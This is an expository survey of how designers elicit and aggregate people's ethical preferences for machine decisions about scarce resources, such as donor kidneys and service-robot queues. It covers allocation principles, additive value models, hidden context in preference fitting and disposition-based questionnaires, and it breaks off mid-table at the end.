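# Eliciting human ethical preferences for machine decisions about scarce resources

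## Allocation dilemmas, dispositions and rankings

Suppose a computer program has to rank two patients for one donor kidney. Ada is 30, has waited one year and would gain about 20 years of life from the transplant. Ben is 60, is much sicker, has waited five years and would gain about 10 years. He also donated a kidney to a stranger long ago. The patient ranked second would have a fair complaint in either case.

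An allocation dilemma is a choice about who receives something scarce when every option leaves someone with a moral claim unserved. Such dilemmas are common in medicine. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that more than 100,000 people are on waiting lists for organs in the United States alone. Smaller dilemmas arise wherever one machine serves several people, such as when two visitors to a shopping mall call the same guide robot. The machine needs priorities, and one way to get them is elicitation, which means asking people questions to learn their preferences in a form that a system can use.

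### Four families of principles

Ethicists were sorting competing claims to scarce resources long before programs had to allocate them. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reduce the usual proposals to eight simple principles in four families. The first family, treating people equally, means giving them equal chances when a resource can't be divided, as with a kidney; a military draft lottery is an example. Emergency rooms apply the second, favouring the worst off, when they treat the sickest first. The third, maximising total benefit, was part of the reasoning in the 1940s when an expert committee gave scarce penicillin to soldiers before civilians and considered how well the drug was likely to work. The fourth, promoting or rewarding social usefulness, includes early vaccination for workers who make the vaccine and priority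 for past organ donors.

Applied to Ada and Ben, the eight principles come out like this:

| Family | Principle | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Either, by chance |
| | First come, first served | Ben |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Ben |
| | Youngest first | Ada |
| Maximising total benefit | Most lives saved | A tie: one kidney, one life |
| | Most years of life saved | Ada |
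| Social usefulness | Instrumental value (future usefulness) | No answer from these facts |
| | Reciprocity (past service) | Ben |

Choosing a family of principles does not by itself determine which patient to treat. Someone who wants to favour the worst off still has to decide whether that means the person who is sickest today or the person who has lived the fewest years.

Persad and colleagues hold that no principle is sufficient alone, and they reject two entirely. They object that first come, first served favors people with the money and connections to reach the queue early, and that sickest first ignores patients who are healthier now but will be just as ill next year. Other ethicists have defended both principles. The system that Persad and colleagues recommend combines five of the other six: priority for the young (with people aged roughly 15 to 40 ranked highest), prognosis, the number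 of lives saved, lotteries between near-equals and, in public health emergencies only, future usefulness. They leave out reciprocity, although they grant that former organ donors seem to deserve it. Under this system, Ada would probably get the kidney. But they describe the system as a framework, not an algorithm, and it doesn't include the numbers a program would need to weigh prognosis against youth when ranking thousands of patients.

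### What a question can be about

The most direct question is a pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses which of two options should come first, such as Ada or Ben. It is easy to answer, but one answer alone doesn't determine which of the next two patients should come first.

To generalize from one case to another, researchers usually assume a linear model. The model scores each patient by multiplying every attribute (any feature that may count, such as years waited) by a fixed weight and adding the results. For example, a model might use only years of life gained, with a weight fixed at 1, and years waited. If a year of waiting has a weight of 2, Ada scores 20 + 2 = 22 and Ben 10 + 10 = 20. If it has a weight of 3, Ada scores 23 and Ben 25. They tie at a weight of 2.5. Doubling both weights does not change the order, so only their ratio matters. The composite allocation score, which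 ranks lung transplant candidates in the United States, is a formula of this type with more attributes.

A researcher can therefore ask about the weight directly ("how many years of life gained should a year of waiting be worth?") or infer it from answers about cases. A respondent who puts Ada first, and whose priorities have this linear form, must value a year of waiting at less than 2.5 years of life gained. A few more comparisons with other patients will narrow the range without requiring the respondent to name a number.

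A third option is to leave the patients out and ask about a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way when its trigger is present. The idea comes from the philosophy of properties. A fragile glass is disposed to break when someone drops it, and it is fragile even if no one ever does. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to morals in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*. They pair a stimulus with a manifestation, and people have the disposition to a greater or lesser degree. For "Give precedence to the sickest", the stimulus is two people who need the same thing, one of them sicker, and the manifestation is serving the sicker one first. The same disposition applies to Ada and Ben and to two people waiting for a lift.

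Donati and colleagues have in mind software that acts for one person within the limits of the law, where individuals have room to differ. A kidney allocation formula, by contrast, has to apply a single rule to everyone on the waiting list.

A ranking puts dispositions, or attributes, in order of priority. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, store each user's rankings for each context in a machine-readable ethical profile. In their example, two users, Alice and Bob, rank six dispositions from 1 to 5, with 5 as the highest. Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs the bathroom. Bob is elderly and wants to get to the pharmacy. In Alice's profile, precedence for people with a small child has rank 4 and precedence for people in urgency has rank 3, so Alice's request scores 7.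 Precedence for the elderly has rank 2, so Bob's request scores 2. In Bob's profile, Alice's request scores 8 and Bob's scores 4. Both profiles favor Alice's request, so the robot stays with her.

Adding up the ranks treats them as weights, so that a 4 counts twice as much as a 2, although a user who was only putting considerations in order never agreed to that ratio.

The last kind of question is about the results of a whole policy, such as whether respondents would prefer a system in which fewer people die on the waiting list or one in which recipients live longer after surgery. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that designers should ask this kind of question, because a question about Ada and Ben mixes up means and ends. A respondent may pick the sicker patient every time in the hope of preventing deaths. But a sickest-first policy can leave people without an organ until they are too ill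 to benefit much from one, which Persad and colleagues list among its disadvantages. Respondents can hardly be expected to foresee that from two patient descriptions. However, people also care about claims that belong to one person, such as Ben's claim to be repaid for the earlier donation, and these may not show up in any statistic about the system.

People will answer differently whatever the question, so a public rule needs aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one rule or score. Suppose three people give a year of waiting weights of 1, 2 and 6, with a year of life gained fixed at 1 as before. The average is 3, which puts Ben first. If the three vote on the case, Ada wins by two to one. Ada also comes first if each person's two weights are rescaled to add up to one before averaging, so that a large number has no extra influence. The three people's answers are the same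 each time, so the choice of method determines who gets the kidney.

### Context-free rankings and two kinds of context

Reichert and colleagues define a rank as a function of the disposition *d* and the context *C*, written rank(*d*, *C*). A ranking is context-free if a disposition that ranks above another in any one context ranks above it in every context. A preference is context-dependent if its order or strength changes with the context.

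The strength of a preference matters for any system that adds up scores. In the example above, a year of waiting counts for more than a year of life gained whether its weight is 2 or 3, but the kidney goes to a different patient depending on which weight is used. A linear model therefore needs both the ranking of attributes and their weights to stay the same across contexts.

A context-free ranking can still respond to the people involved. Reichert and colleagues separate a user's status (in a hurry, elderly, disabled) from the surrounding context (a mall, an airport). Someone who puts the sickest first in every context will serve Ben today if he is sicker than Ada, and Ada next year if she is sicker by then. The weight given to sickness relative to everything else must stay constant. Reichert and colleagues' definition allows a different ranking for each context, but their published example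 gives ranks for only one, so it cannot show how much anyone's priorities would change between contexts.

There are good reasons for some of them to change with the circumstances. Future usefulness is a sensible ground for priority in an epidemic, when a vaccinated nurse can protect other people, but a poor one in an ordinary week. Persad and colleagues note that funeral directors might be essential to public health in an influenza pandemic but are irrelevant to a shortage of intensive care beds. The length of the shortage matters too. Treating Ben now and Ada later may save both if another kidney will arrive next week, but if kidneys are always short, helping Ada later means depriving somebody else. Past allocations could also matter. If the last ten kidneys all went to patients of Ada's age, Ben's claim looks stronger, even though nothing about him has changed.

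Official guidance also allows the ranking of principles to change with circumstances. In its COVID-19 framework, NEAC, New Zealand's national ethics advisory committee, drew on World Health Organization advice to suggest that first come, first served may be the best-justified principle when ventilators are only slightly scarce, but that priority for those most in need may replace it as they become scarcer. Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, reviewed the guidance that governments and expert bodies issued during the pandemic and found five recurring values: benefiting people and preventing harm, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity and instrumental value. They regard these values as universal but their relative weight as variable. Reciprocity, for instance, might count for more in a pandemic that put health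 workers at much higher risk.

All of these are facts about the situation. An answer can also change because of how the question is presented, such as the order in which the two patients appear or the use of a loaded word, even though these don't affect either patient's claim to a kidney.

Donati and colleagues discuss a scenario in which the gate of a private park is open, the trees are full of ripe fruit and no one is around. An earlier questionnaire asked whether the respondent would "steal some", and the 2026 paper changes this to "grab one". The facts of the scenario are the same, so if more people said yes to the new verb, a designer would learn about the effect of the verb. Donati and colleagues also imagine a version in which fruit lies rotting on the ground. They expect that some people would switch from no to yes because of the waste, and those people would have a reason for changing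 their answer.

Allocation surveys have had the same problem. Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, points to one that defined the sickest patients as "those who need the organ most urgently". The word "need" may itself make the principle sound right.

The line is harder to draw in practice than these examples suggest, mostly because survey questions omit details. If a question omits when the next kidney will become available, each respondent has to guess. Two people with the same priorities may then give opposite answers about Ada and Ben because they imagined different shortages. A designer would be wrong to record this difference as either moral disagreement or noise.

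### Why designers ask people at all

One reason is that no agreed theory supplies the weights. Utilitarians add up benefits and burdens. Others start from intuitions about cases and test how well they fit together, or ask what a virtuous person would decide. Persad notes that these approaches agree on much, such as not killing innocent people, but differ on harming a few to help many. A surgeon can estimate how long Ada's new kidney will last, but Persad doubts that doctors have any special knowledge of how society should weigh those years against Ben's wait. Someone still has to choose a weight, such as 2 or 3, and if the designers consult no one, they choose it themselves.

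The other reason is that people whose lives depend on a rule have a claim to be heard about it. The committee that rationed penicillin took no public input. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and critics attacked the policy for favouring parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues make public discussion and revision a condition of legitimacy. Emanuel and Persad add that the affected public, not just experts and interest groups, must be able to assess and comment on a plan, and they list surveys, deliberation and formal comment periods as ways to do this. A survey cannot prove that the majority is right, which is a standing objection to eliciting preferences this way, but it can show where people disagree and which rules they would refuse to accept.

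Researchers elicit these preferences in several ways. Some studies use questionnaires in which people rate their reasons for acting in everyday dilemmas or rank general dispositions. Many more ask people to choose between two patients, much as the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable car accidents, asked them to choose between two outcomes of a crash. Experimenters also randomly assign people to different versions of a situation or question, which is the clearest way to find out which kinds of context affect the answers. A few studies question the same people again to see whether they give the same answers. In the United States, public weighting exercises have informed the formulas that rank real transplant candidates. Zilberstein and colleagues have people compare the results of entire policies. Recently, researchers have also given language models the same choices and compared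 their answers with people's.

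## Theory: when one ranking can serve every context

Researchers can ask people about only a tiny share of the cases a program will have to decide. They use fixed weights to infer a person's priorities in the rest, but the inferences are correct only if those priorities have a certain structure, which mathematicians and decision analysts had worked out by the 1970s.

### Preferential independence

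The formula that decision analysts use is a little more general than the linear model. It gives an option *a* the value

*v*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*)

where *v*₁(*a*) is the option's score on the first attribute, *w*₁ is the weight of that attribute, and so on. In the linear model the score is the attribute itself, such as 5 for five years waited. The additive formula also allows a curve, so that a tenth year of waiting can earn fewer points than the first. Neither version allows the points for one attribute to depend on another attribute.

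A single ranking can serve every context only if people's preferences meet certain conditions. In their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call the main one preferential independence, which means that the rate at which a person trades one attribute for another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. For example, someone who would give up two years of life gained to favor a patient who has waited a year longer when both patients are 30 must accept the same exchange when both are 60. If this holds for every pair of attributes, and at least three attributes matter, then an additive formula can reproduce the person's whole ranking, given some technical conditions.

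The situation has to meet the same condition. An epidemic, for example, is like an attribute that has the same level for every patient. In an additive formula it adds the same points to everyone, so it can never change who comes first.

The additive formula fails in a standard case from health economics. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points out that nobody can value a health gain by adding points for its length to points for its quality, because an extension of zero years is worthless however healthy the patient would have been. Economists multiply the two instead. In the example of Ada and Ben, suppose a year gained in full health counts 1 and a year waited counts 2. If both would be in full health after the transplant, Ada leads by 22 to 20, as before. If both would live at half of full health, Ada scores 10 + 2 = 12 and Ben 5 + 10 = 15. The same change to both patients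 reverses their order, which could not happen under an additive formula with separate points for length and quality. Here it is easy to make the formula additive again by replacing length and quality with a single attribute, healthy years gained.

With only two attributes there is no third one to vary, so analysts need a different test, which Morton calls the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a respondent thinks that a rise in waiting time from 1 year to 2 exactly makes up for a fall in life gained from 10 years to 8, and also for a fall from 30 to 26. If a rise in waiting time from 5 years to 7 also makes up for the fall from 10 to 8, it must make up for the fall from 30 to 26 too. Morton's example of a failure is a house where extra space is welcome if the house is cheap, because there is money left over for parties, but only means more cleaning if the house is expensive.

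Passing these tests establishes only the order of the options. An analyst who wants to read a gap of 10 points as twice as strong a preference as a gap of 5 needs further assumptions about strength of preference, which Morton notes can't be observed in people's choices. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some published applications omit those assumptions and justify an additive formula by preferential independence alone. This omission matters for any system that adds one user's points to another's.

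### Kagan's additive fallacy

The same problem arises in a method that moral philosophers often use. To find out whether a factor matters, they describe two cases that differ only in that factor and ask whether one seems worse. James Rachels used such a pair to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In one case a man drowns his young cousin, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and does nothing. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference cannot matter in euthanasia either.

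Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the last step because it assumes that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, so that a factor which adds nothing in one pair of cases adds nothing anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out two of Kagan's objections. First, someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die, and if Rachels's inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Second, the inference gives no reason to think the factors add up, when they could just as well multiply.

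Choice experiments that vary one attribute at a time can lead to the same mistake. Suppose researchers ask respondents to choose between two patients who differ only in that one is a nurse, in an ordinary week, and the respondents split evenly. If the researchers then give being a nurse a weight of zero, their formula will also ignore it in an epidemic, when many of the same respondents might put the nurse first.

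The best reply is that "nurse" was the wrong description, because people care whether treating this patient now will protect others, and in the ordinary week it would not have. If the factors are described finely enough, each may make the same difference in every context. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends a general view of this kind, on which the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from whatever is valuable for its own sake.

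Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that the reply is always available, and also what it costs. Brown's example comes from Kant, who held that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Give the four possible cases these values:

| Case | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 |
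| Vicious and happy | 0 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first pair and subtracts 2 in the second, so it has no fixed weight. But we can divide the cases into stranger parts, with "not both virtuous and happy" worth −2, "not both virtuous and unhappy" 0, "not both vicious and unhappy" 2, and "not both vicious and happy" 4. The virtuous and happy person has the last three parts, which sum to the correct value, 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The parts also sum to the correct values in the other three cases. Brown proves that the same method works for any values, which means that additivity in this sense rules out no view about which cases are better.

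Brown anticipates the objection that this is cheating, since the values of the parts ought to explain the value of the whole, and replies that the paper concerns only whether additivity excludes any ranking. A designer also needs to predict answers that haven't been collected. The four cases needed four numbers, each worked out from the answers it was supposed to predict, and those numbers imply nothing about a fifth case. "Will protect others" is a better attribute than "nurse" because it also gives an answer about the funeral director in a pandemic, without anyone having to ask about that case. A finer description is worth adding only if it predicts answers to new questions instead of just restating old ones.

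### When the other options matter

A scoring formula scores each patient separately. Ada's 22 points are the same whether she competes with Ben alone or with Ben and ten others, so the formula never reverses the order of two patients because a third has joined the list. People sometimes do reverse their choices in this way, and they can have good reasons for it.

The economist Amartya Sen usually illustrates this menu dependence with a fruit basket. A polite guest takes an apple if two are left but nothing if only one is left. The second apple changes the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, even though the guest never eats more than one. A clinic worker who could take a leftover vaccine dose might likewise leave the last one for somebody else.

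In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) traces some such patterns to the process of choosing, including who chooses. The clinic worker might be glad to have the last dose if a manager assigned it. Similarly, a user who would give up a robot's help when asked might still want the robot to stay when the decision is not theirs. In that case, asking what the user would do gives the wrong answer about what the robot should do.

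Redescribing the options works here too. "Taking the last dose" and "taking a dose when another remains" can count as different options with different scores. But these descriptions depend on what else is on the menu, so a program can no longer score an option from that option's record alone.

A related difficulty arises when a program can select several options together. Morton cannot say what coffee is worth without knowing whether milk comes with it, and suggests treating the two as one option. The same problem arises for patients who need both a heart and a kidney, since the value of either organ may depend on whether the patient also receives the other.

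### When nobody records the context

Suppose that a person's priorities do change with the situation and the designer keeps only one ranking. This person ranks three dispositions for ventilators in an epidemic and again for appointments at an ordinary clinic, with 1 as the highest rank:

| Disposition | Epidemic | Clinic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefit first | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst off first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
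| First in the queue first | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The person has a strict order over the three in both places, but anyone reading only the last column would conclude that the person is indifferent between them. A program that broke this apparent tie at random would start from the wrong disposition two times out of three.

The average rank also depends on how many of the questions concern each context. If four out of five concern the clinic, the average is 1.4 for the queue, 2 for the worst off and 2.6 for benefit. This breaks the tie, but the single ranking is now the same as the clinic's, and the program would apply it to ventilators too.

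It would be reassuring if only a careless designer averaged ranks, but the standard statistical method has much the same effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when people's answers depend on hidden context, meaning any information that influences the answers but is missing from the data that researchers fit. The epidemic could be hidden context, and so could the respondent's identity or a passing mistake. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option *a* a score *u*(*a*) and predicts that people will choose *a* over *b* with probability

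*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. Researchers look for the scores that make the actual answers most likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, these scores put the options in the order of their Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that ranks each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

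Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If the fitted scores predict an average win rate for an option that is too low, raising its score improves the fit, and if the prediction is too high, lowering the score does. The predicted and actual averages must therefore match for every option at the best fit. An option's predicted average rises with its score, so the option that wins most often gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited answers and lets every option have its own score.

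The Borda count can equally be computed from average ranks, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Here is a person whose answers come 60% from a clinic, where the order is queue, worst off, benefit, and 40% from an emergency room, where it is worst off, benefit, queue:

| Disposition | Wins against queue | Wins against worst off | Wins against benefit | Borda count | Average rank |
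|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst off | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Queue | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Benefit | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 2.6 |

The fitted scores put the worst off first, although the queue wins both of its comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe this as Borda's tendency to favor compromise, because it rewards options that do reasonably well everywhere. Without benefit in the questionnaire, the queue beats the worst off by 60% to 40% and comes first. Including benefit therefore changes which of the other two wins, even though benefit ranks below the worst off in both settings. This is also menu dependence, but there is no reason for it like the polite guest's. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate options can have a similar effect, so a questionnaire with several wordings of one disposition could skew the result.

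Borda also ignores how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If the information annoys each of 80 richer students by 1 point and benefits each of 20 poorer ones by 50, including it has a net benefit of 920 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers show that the fitted order matches the order of average benefit when hidden context makes every option's value vary around its average in the same way. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't regard ignoring the stakes as purely a defect, since a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

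Allocation formulas carry an added risk because their scores must be linear in a few attributes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, under this restriction, the standard fitting method can rank two options in the wrong order even when every voter agrees on the right one.

Researchers can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a spread of scores to each option, reasoning that a wide spread points to an unrecorded influence. They tried this on ratings of chatbot answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which was which in the model's data. In one version of the method, the recorded features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the mixture. A designer with such a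 result would know to look for a missing fact, but would still have to find out that it was an epidemic.

### Adding the context to the description

Once the designer knows the context, the obvious fix is to record it. "Benefit in an epidemic" and "benefit at a clinic" become separate entries, which removes the false tie in the average-rank example. The ethical profiles of Reichert and colleagues already allow this.

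*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyzes a drawback of richer descriptions when one rule serves many people. Suppose a third of respondents rank three patients A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Every respondent is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can fit these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A description too thin to distinguish A from C removes the cycle, but it also forces a tie between them, even though two thirds of respondents prefer C.

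Dong and colleagues prove that the error of any fitted score splits into exactly these two parts, one from lost detail and one from disagreement that no single score can express. As the description gets more detailed, the smallest possible error from lost detail falls, while the smallest possible error from disagreement tends to rise. When they tested this on people's preferences about jokes and sushi and on judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

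The second part of the error comes from pooling conflicting answers. A single user with a consistent ranking in each recorded context produces no circular preferences, so this result doesn't count against a detailed personal profile. It does matter for a kidney formula, which has to combine the views of a whole public. In that case, more detail about the patients may reveal conflicts that someone has to settle by other means.

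The user's patience limits the personal profile. Six dispositions make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so comparing every pair in 20 contexts takes 300 comparisons, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each. A good sorting procedure can skip pairs whose order follows from earlier answers, and never needs more than 10 comparisons per context, or 200 in total. These comparisons give only the order of the dispositions, not their weights. More than 20 contexts may also be needed, since five yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is an epidemic and whether the shortage will last, define 32. Ten such facts define 1,024 contexts, which would take 15,360 comparisons if every pair were compared. Better questions help only up to a point, because any method needs a great many answers if preferences can take any form.

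### Between one ranking and hundreds of questions

One approach is to keep only the rankings that hold in every context. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. The person who answered about the clinic and the emergency room puts the worst off above benefit in both, so that ranking is kept, while the queue stays unplaced. For the person with opposite rankings for epidemic and clinic, no ranking is kept. A partial order doesn't treat unranked options as equal, but a kidney still has to go to someone. Sen calls this decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. His answer is to pick an option that no other option beats, even if it does not beat all the others. Several patients may qualify, and a program would then need a lottery or a human to choose between them.

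A rule with exceptions makes stronger assumptions. The designer elicits one default ranking and then asks where it fails, which produces rules such as "follow the queue, unless there is an epidemic". With 15 comparisons for the default and 15 for each exception, a rule with three exceptions requires 60 comparisons instead of 300. Some people describe their own reasoning similarly, with thresholds past which another consideration takes over. The approach is weak where exceptions overlap. If one applies in an epidemic and another when a patient has already been turned away twice, someone must decide which prevails when both are true. An exception that nobody thought of also goes unnoticed until the program gets a case wrong.

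Designers can also let contexts share parameters. Each disposition gets a base weight, and each fact about the situation raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. If a year of life gained always counts 1, and a year of waiting normally counts 3 but 2 in an epidemic, then Ben gets the kidney in normal times and Ada gets it in an epidemic. For six dispositions and five yes-or-no facts, the designer needs 36 numbers (6 base weights and 30 adjustments), compared with 192 for separate weights in all 32 contexts. To use fewer numbers, the designer has to assume that an epidemic lowers the weight of waiting by the same amount whether the shortage lasts a week or a year. Kagan's objection applies to that assumption as it did to the original weights.

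Dietrich and List (2015), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, propose a more ambitious kind of shared structure. In their theory, a person has one underlying preference over the properties of options. The context can change which properties the person attends to, or can itself be something the person cares about. A single concern might explain the two opposite rankings in the average-rank example. At the clinic, everyone will see a doctor today, so little is at stake except the fairness of the order. When ventilators run out, some patients will get nothing, so benefit becomes urgent. If this explanation is right, the person should also put benefit first when blood is short after an earthquake, a context that neither ranking mentions. A designer can test this by asking the person, and a wrong prediction would show that the two rankings need a different explanation.

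## Questionnaires that rate and rank dispositions

Researchers at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy want to give people software that acts on their moral priorities. *Exosoul* (2022) describes the goal as a personalized "software exoskeleton", a program that mediates between its user and other digital systems. Such a program might offer the user's slot in an electronic queue to someone in a wheelchair, or suggest an ethically sourced product over a cheaper one. The group has developed a questionnaire to find out what people prefer, a formal model that turns answers into dispositions, and software that lets robots act on rankings of dispositions. It has not yet joined these parts, and the robots in its trials used profiles the researchers made up.

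### Preferences within the law

The project borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. *Soft ethics* (Floridi, 2018) describes hard ethics broadly as what is morally right or wrong, whether or not it is legal, and soft ethics as what people ought to do beyond existing legislation. The robot papers use both terms more narrowly. For Reichert and colleagues, hard ethics means laws and regulations, and soft ethics means the user's own preferences. Their robot obeys the law first and consults the user's profile only about what the law leaves open.

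The narrower definition of hard ethics matters when a preference is legal but objectionable. Suppose a user wants people who don't speak the local language to go last at every elevator, and no law forbids it. Hard ethics as Floridi defines it might still rule this out, but the narrower version could not. Donati and colleagues accept that their software would serve people with opposed values, and compare the software to a free press, which they value whatever it publishes. They expect built-in limits to block unlawful preferences, and note that stricter laws would leave less for users to decide.

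### Thirteen scenarios

The group's first questionnaire measured traits such as honesty, narcissism and idealism to predict how people act, but the traits were poor predictors. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) therefore started again with thirteen short, concrete scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no question about what the respondent would do. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. The respondent, who is about to leave, must decide whether to stop and help. In another, the respondent finds a wallet containing €1,000 and no identification, and is asked whether they would take it to the police.

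After each answer, respondents rate how much four things influenced their choice, from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much): the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law. Alfieri and colleagues chose these four to cover consequences and rules at both the personal and social levels. The ratings can distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. One person may leave the fruit in the private park because taking it is illegal, and another because someone might see. If the park became public, only the first person would lose their reason for leaving the fruit.

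In a pilot in Italian, 122 people took part and 88 finished, in 26 minutes on average, or about two minutes per scenario. Of the 88, 76 said they would not steal the fruit. Another scenario concerned a lie that damages the good name of someone the respondent knows, and 14 people said they would not tell that person about it. These two groups gave the following average ratings:

| What weighed on the choice | Would not steal the fruit | Would not mention the lie |
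|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| Consequences for me | 3.76 | 4.36 |
| Personal experiences | 4.01 | 4.43 |
| Respect for the law | 4.04 | 1.71 |

Alfieri and colleagues designed the fruit scenario to bring out respect for the law, and they take its average rating of 4.04 as a sign that the design worked. But personal experiences scored almost the same, and for the lie they scored higher than the consequences for oneself, even though the researchers single out those consequences as the explanation. The rating for the law is more convincing because it is high for the fruit and low for the lie, where no law is at stake. Personal experiences averaged above 4 in every result the paper reports. The researchers concede that this rating is not very informative and plan to split it into the gratification people get from a choice and how the choice makes them look to others.

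The pilot did not compare answers with behavior, so it can't show that the scenarios predict behavior any better than the traits did. Other researchers still use traits. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which aims to personalize robots, has a 78-item questionnaire on topics such as personality, empathy and trust in robots. The thirteen scenarios require 65 answers, a similar burden. They also let respondents give their reasons, but the scenarios that Alfieri and colleagues print are about helping, donating and cheating, and none involves deciding which of two people should go first.

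### From an answer to a disposition

An answer about ripe fruit is useful to a robot in an airport only if it generalizes. In a first version of the model, *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) treats the details of a scenario as triggers. At the post office, the broken machine and the clerk in difficulty trigger a disposition to help, and stopping to help is its manifestation. Each scenario puts pressure on one or more of the four reasons, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and a preference found in one scenario is meant to apply to every scenario with the same combination. These categories are very broad. Helping a clerk for five minutes and giving up a place on a waiting list could both fall under "consequences for others", but many people would do only the first.

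The model also needs a check on which answers to trust. According to the 2024 paper, someone who rates the consequences for others a 4 has a sound justification if they help the clerk but not if they walk away, and the model learns nothing from the second answer. The paper leaves this check to an "oracle", a function that the researchers assume they can build. The check could reject a well-reasoned answer, since the person who walks away may have thought hard about the others in line and concluded that a stranger handing out numbers would add to the confusion.

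In 2026, Donati and colleagues replaced the oracle with a calculation. The designer describes the setting as a list of true-or-false facts, such as "private property" and "no one observing". The designer then scores each possible action from 1 to 5 on consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms (which take the place of the law) and personal experience, in that order. In their example, grabbing a fruit scores (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it (5, 2, 5, 4). A user grabs one and gives the ratings (1, 5, 1, 5). To compare the user's ratings with the designer's, the model takes the smaller number in each position, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger numbers:

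(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9 / 12 = 0.75

Identical ratings would give 1. The threshold in the example is 0.7, so the model accepts the answer and stores the disposition that the user chooses the action scoring (1, 4, 1, 3) when these two actions are available in this setting.

The test can reject sensible answers. Suppose another user grabs a fruit for a hungry friend and agrees with the designer about everything except the consequences for others, which this user rates 5 instead of 1. The similarity is then 9 / 13, or about 0.69, and the model discards the answer, even though the user had a good reason that the designer hadn't thought of. Designers can lower the threshold, but they would then also accept more careless answers.

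When the software meets a new situation, it looks for a stored disposition that fits. For instance, a user's assistant might have to decide whether to swap places in a queue with a person in a wheelchair. If no stored disposition matches, the assistant could use the one that differs in the fewest facts. This treats all facts as equally important, so "emergency" would count no more than "indoors". Donati and colleagues present this method as one of several options, including doing nothing and choosing at random, and leave the decision to whoever builds the system.

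Donati and colleagues also assume that people behave consistently in similar situations. If a kind person snaps at a colleague during a stressful day, then under their model the person is still kind and the stress interfered. That seems right for stress, but it makes it hard to recognize preferences that do depend on context. Someone who gives way to strangers in a hospital but not in an airport could have two different preferences, or one preference that something about airports interferes with. The choices look the same either way, so a designer would have to ask which of the two the person wants the software to imitate. Donati and colleagues collected no data, so nobody yet knows how often the assumption fails.

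### One robot, two profiles

In the robot papers, users grade dispositions directly, which avoids the problem of generalizing from scenarios. An ethical profile is a pair (*D*, *R*), where *D* is a set of dispositions *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ and *R* contains one order of them for each context. In context *C*, disposition *d*ⱼ can be placed below or level with *d*ₖ only if rank(*d*ⱼ, *C*) ≤ rank(*d*ₖ, *C*). The definition allows ties and lets a user leave some pairs unranked.

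In the example of Alice and Bob, Reichert and colleagues use these ranks:

| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
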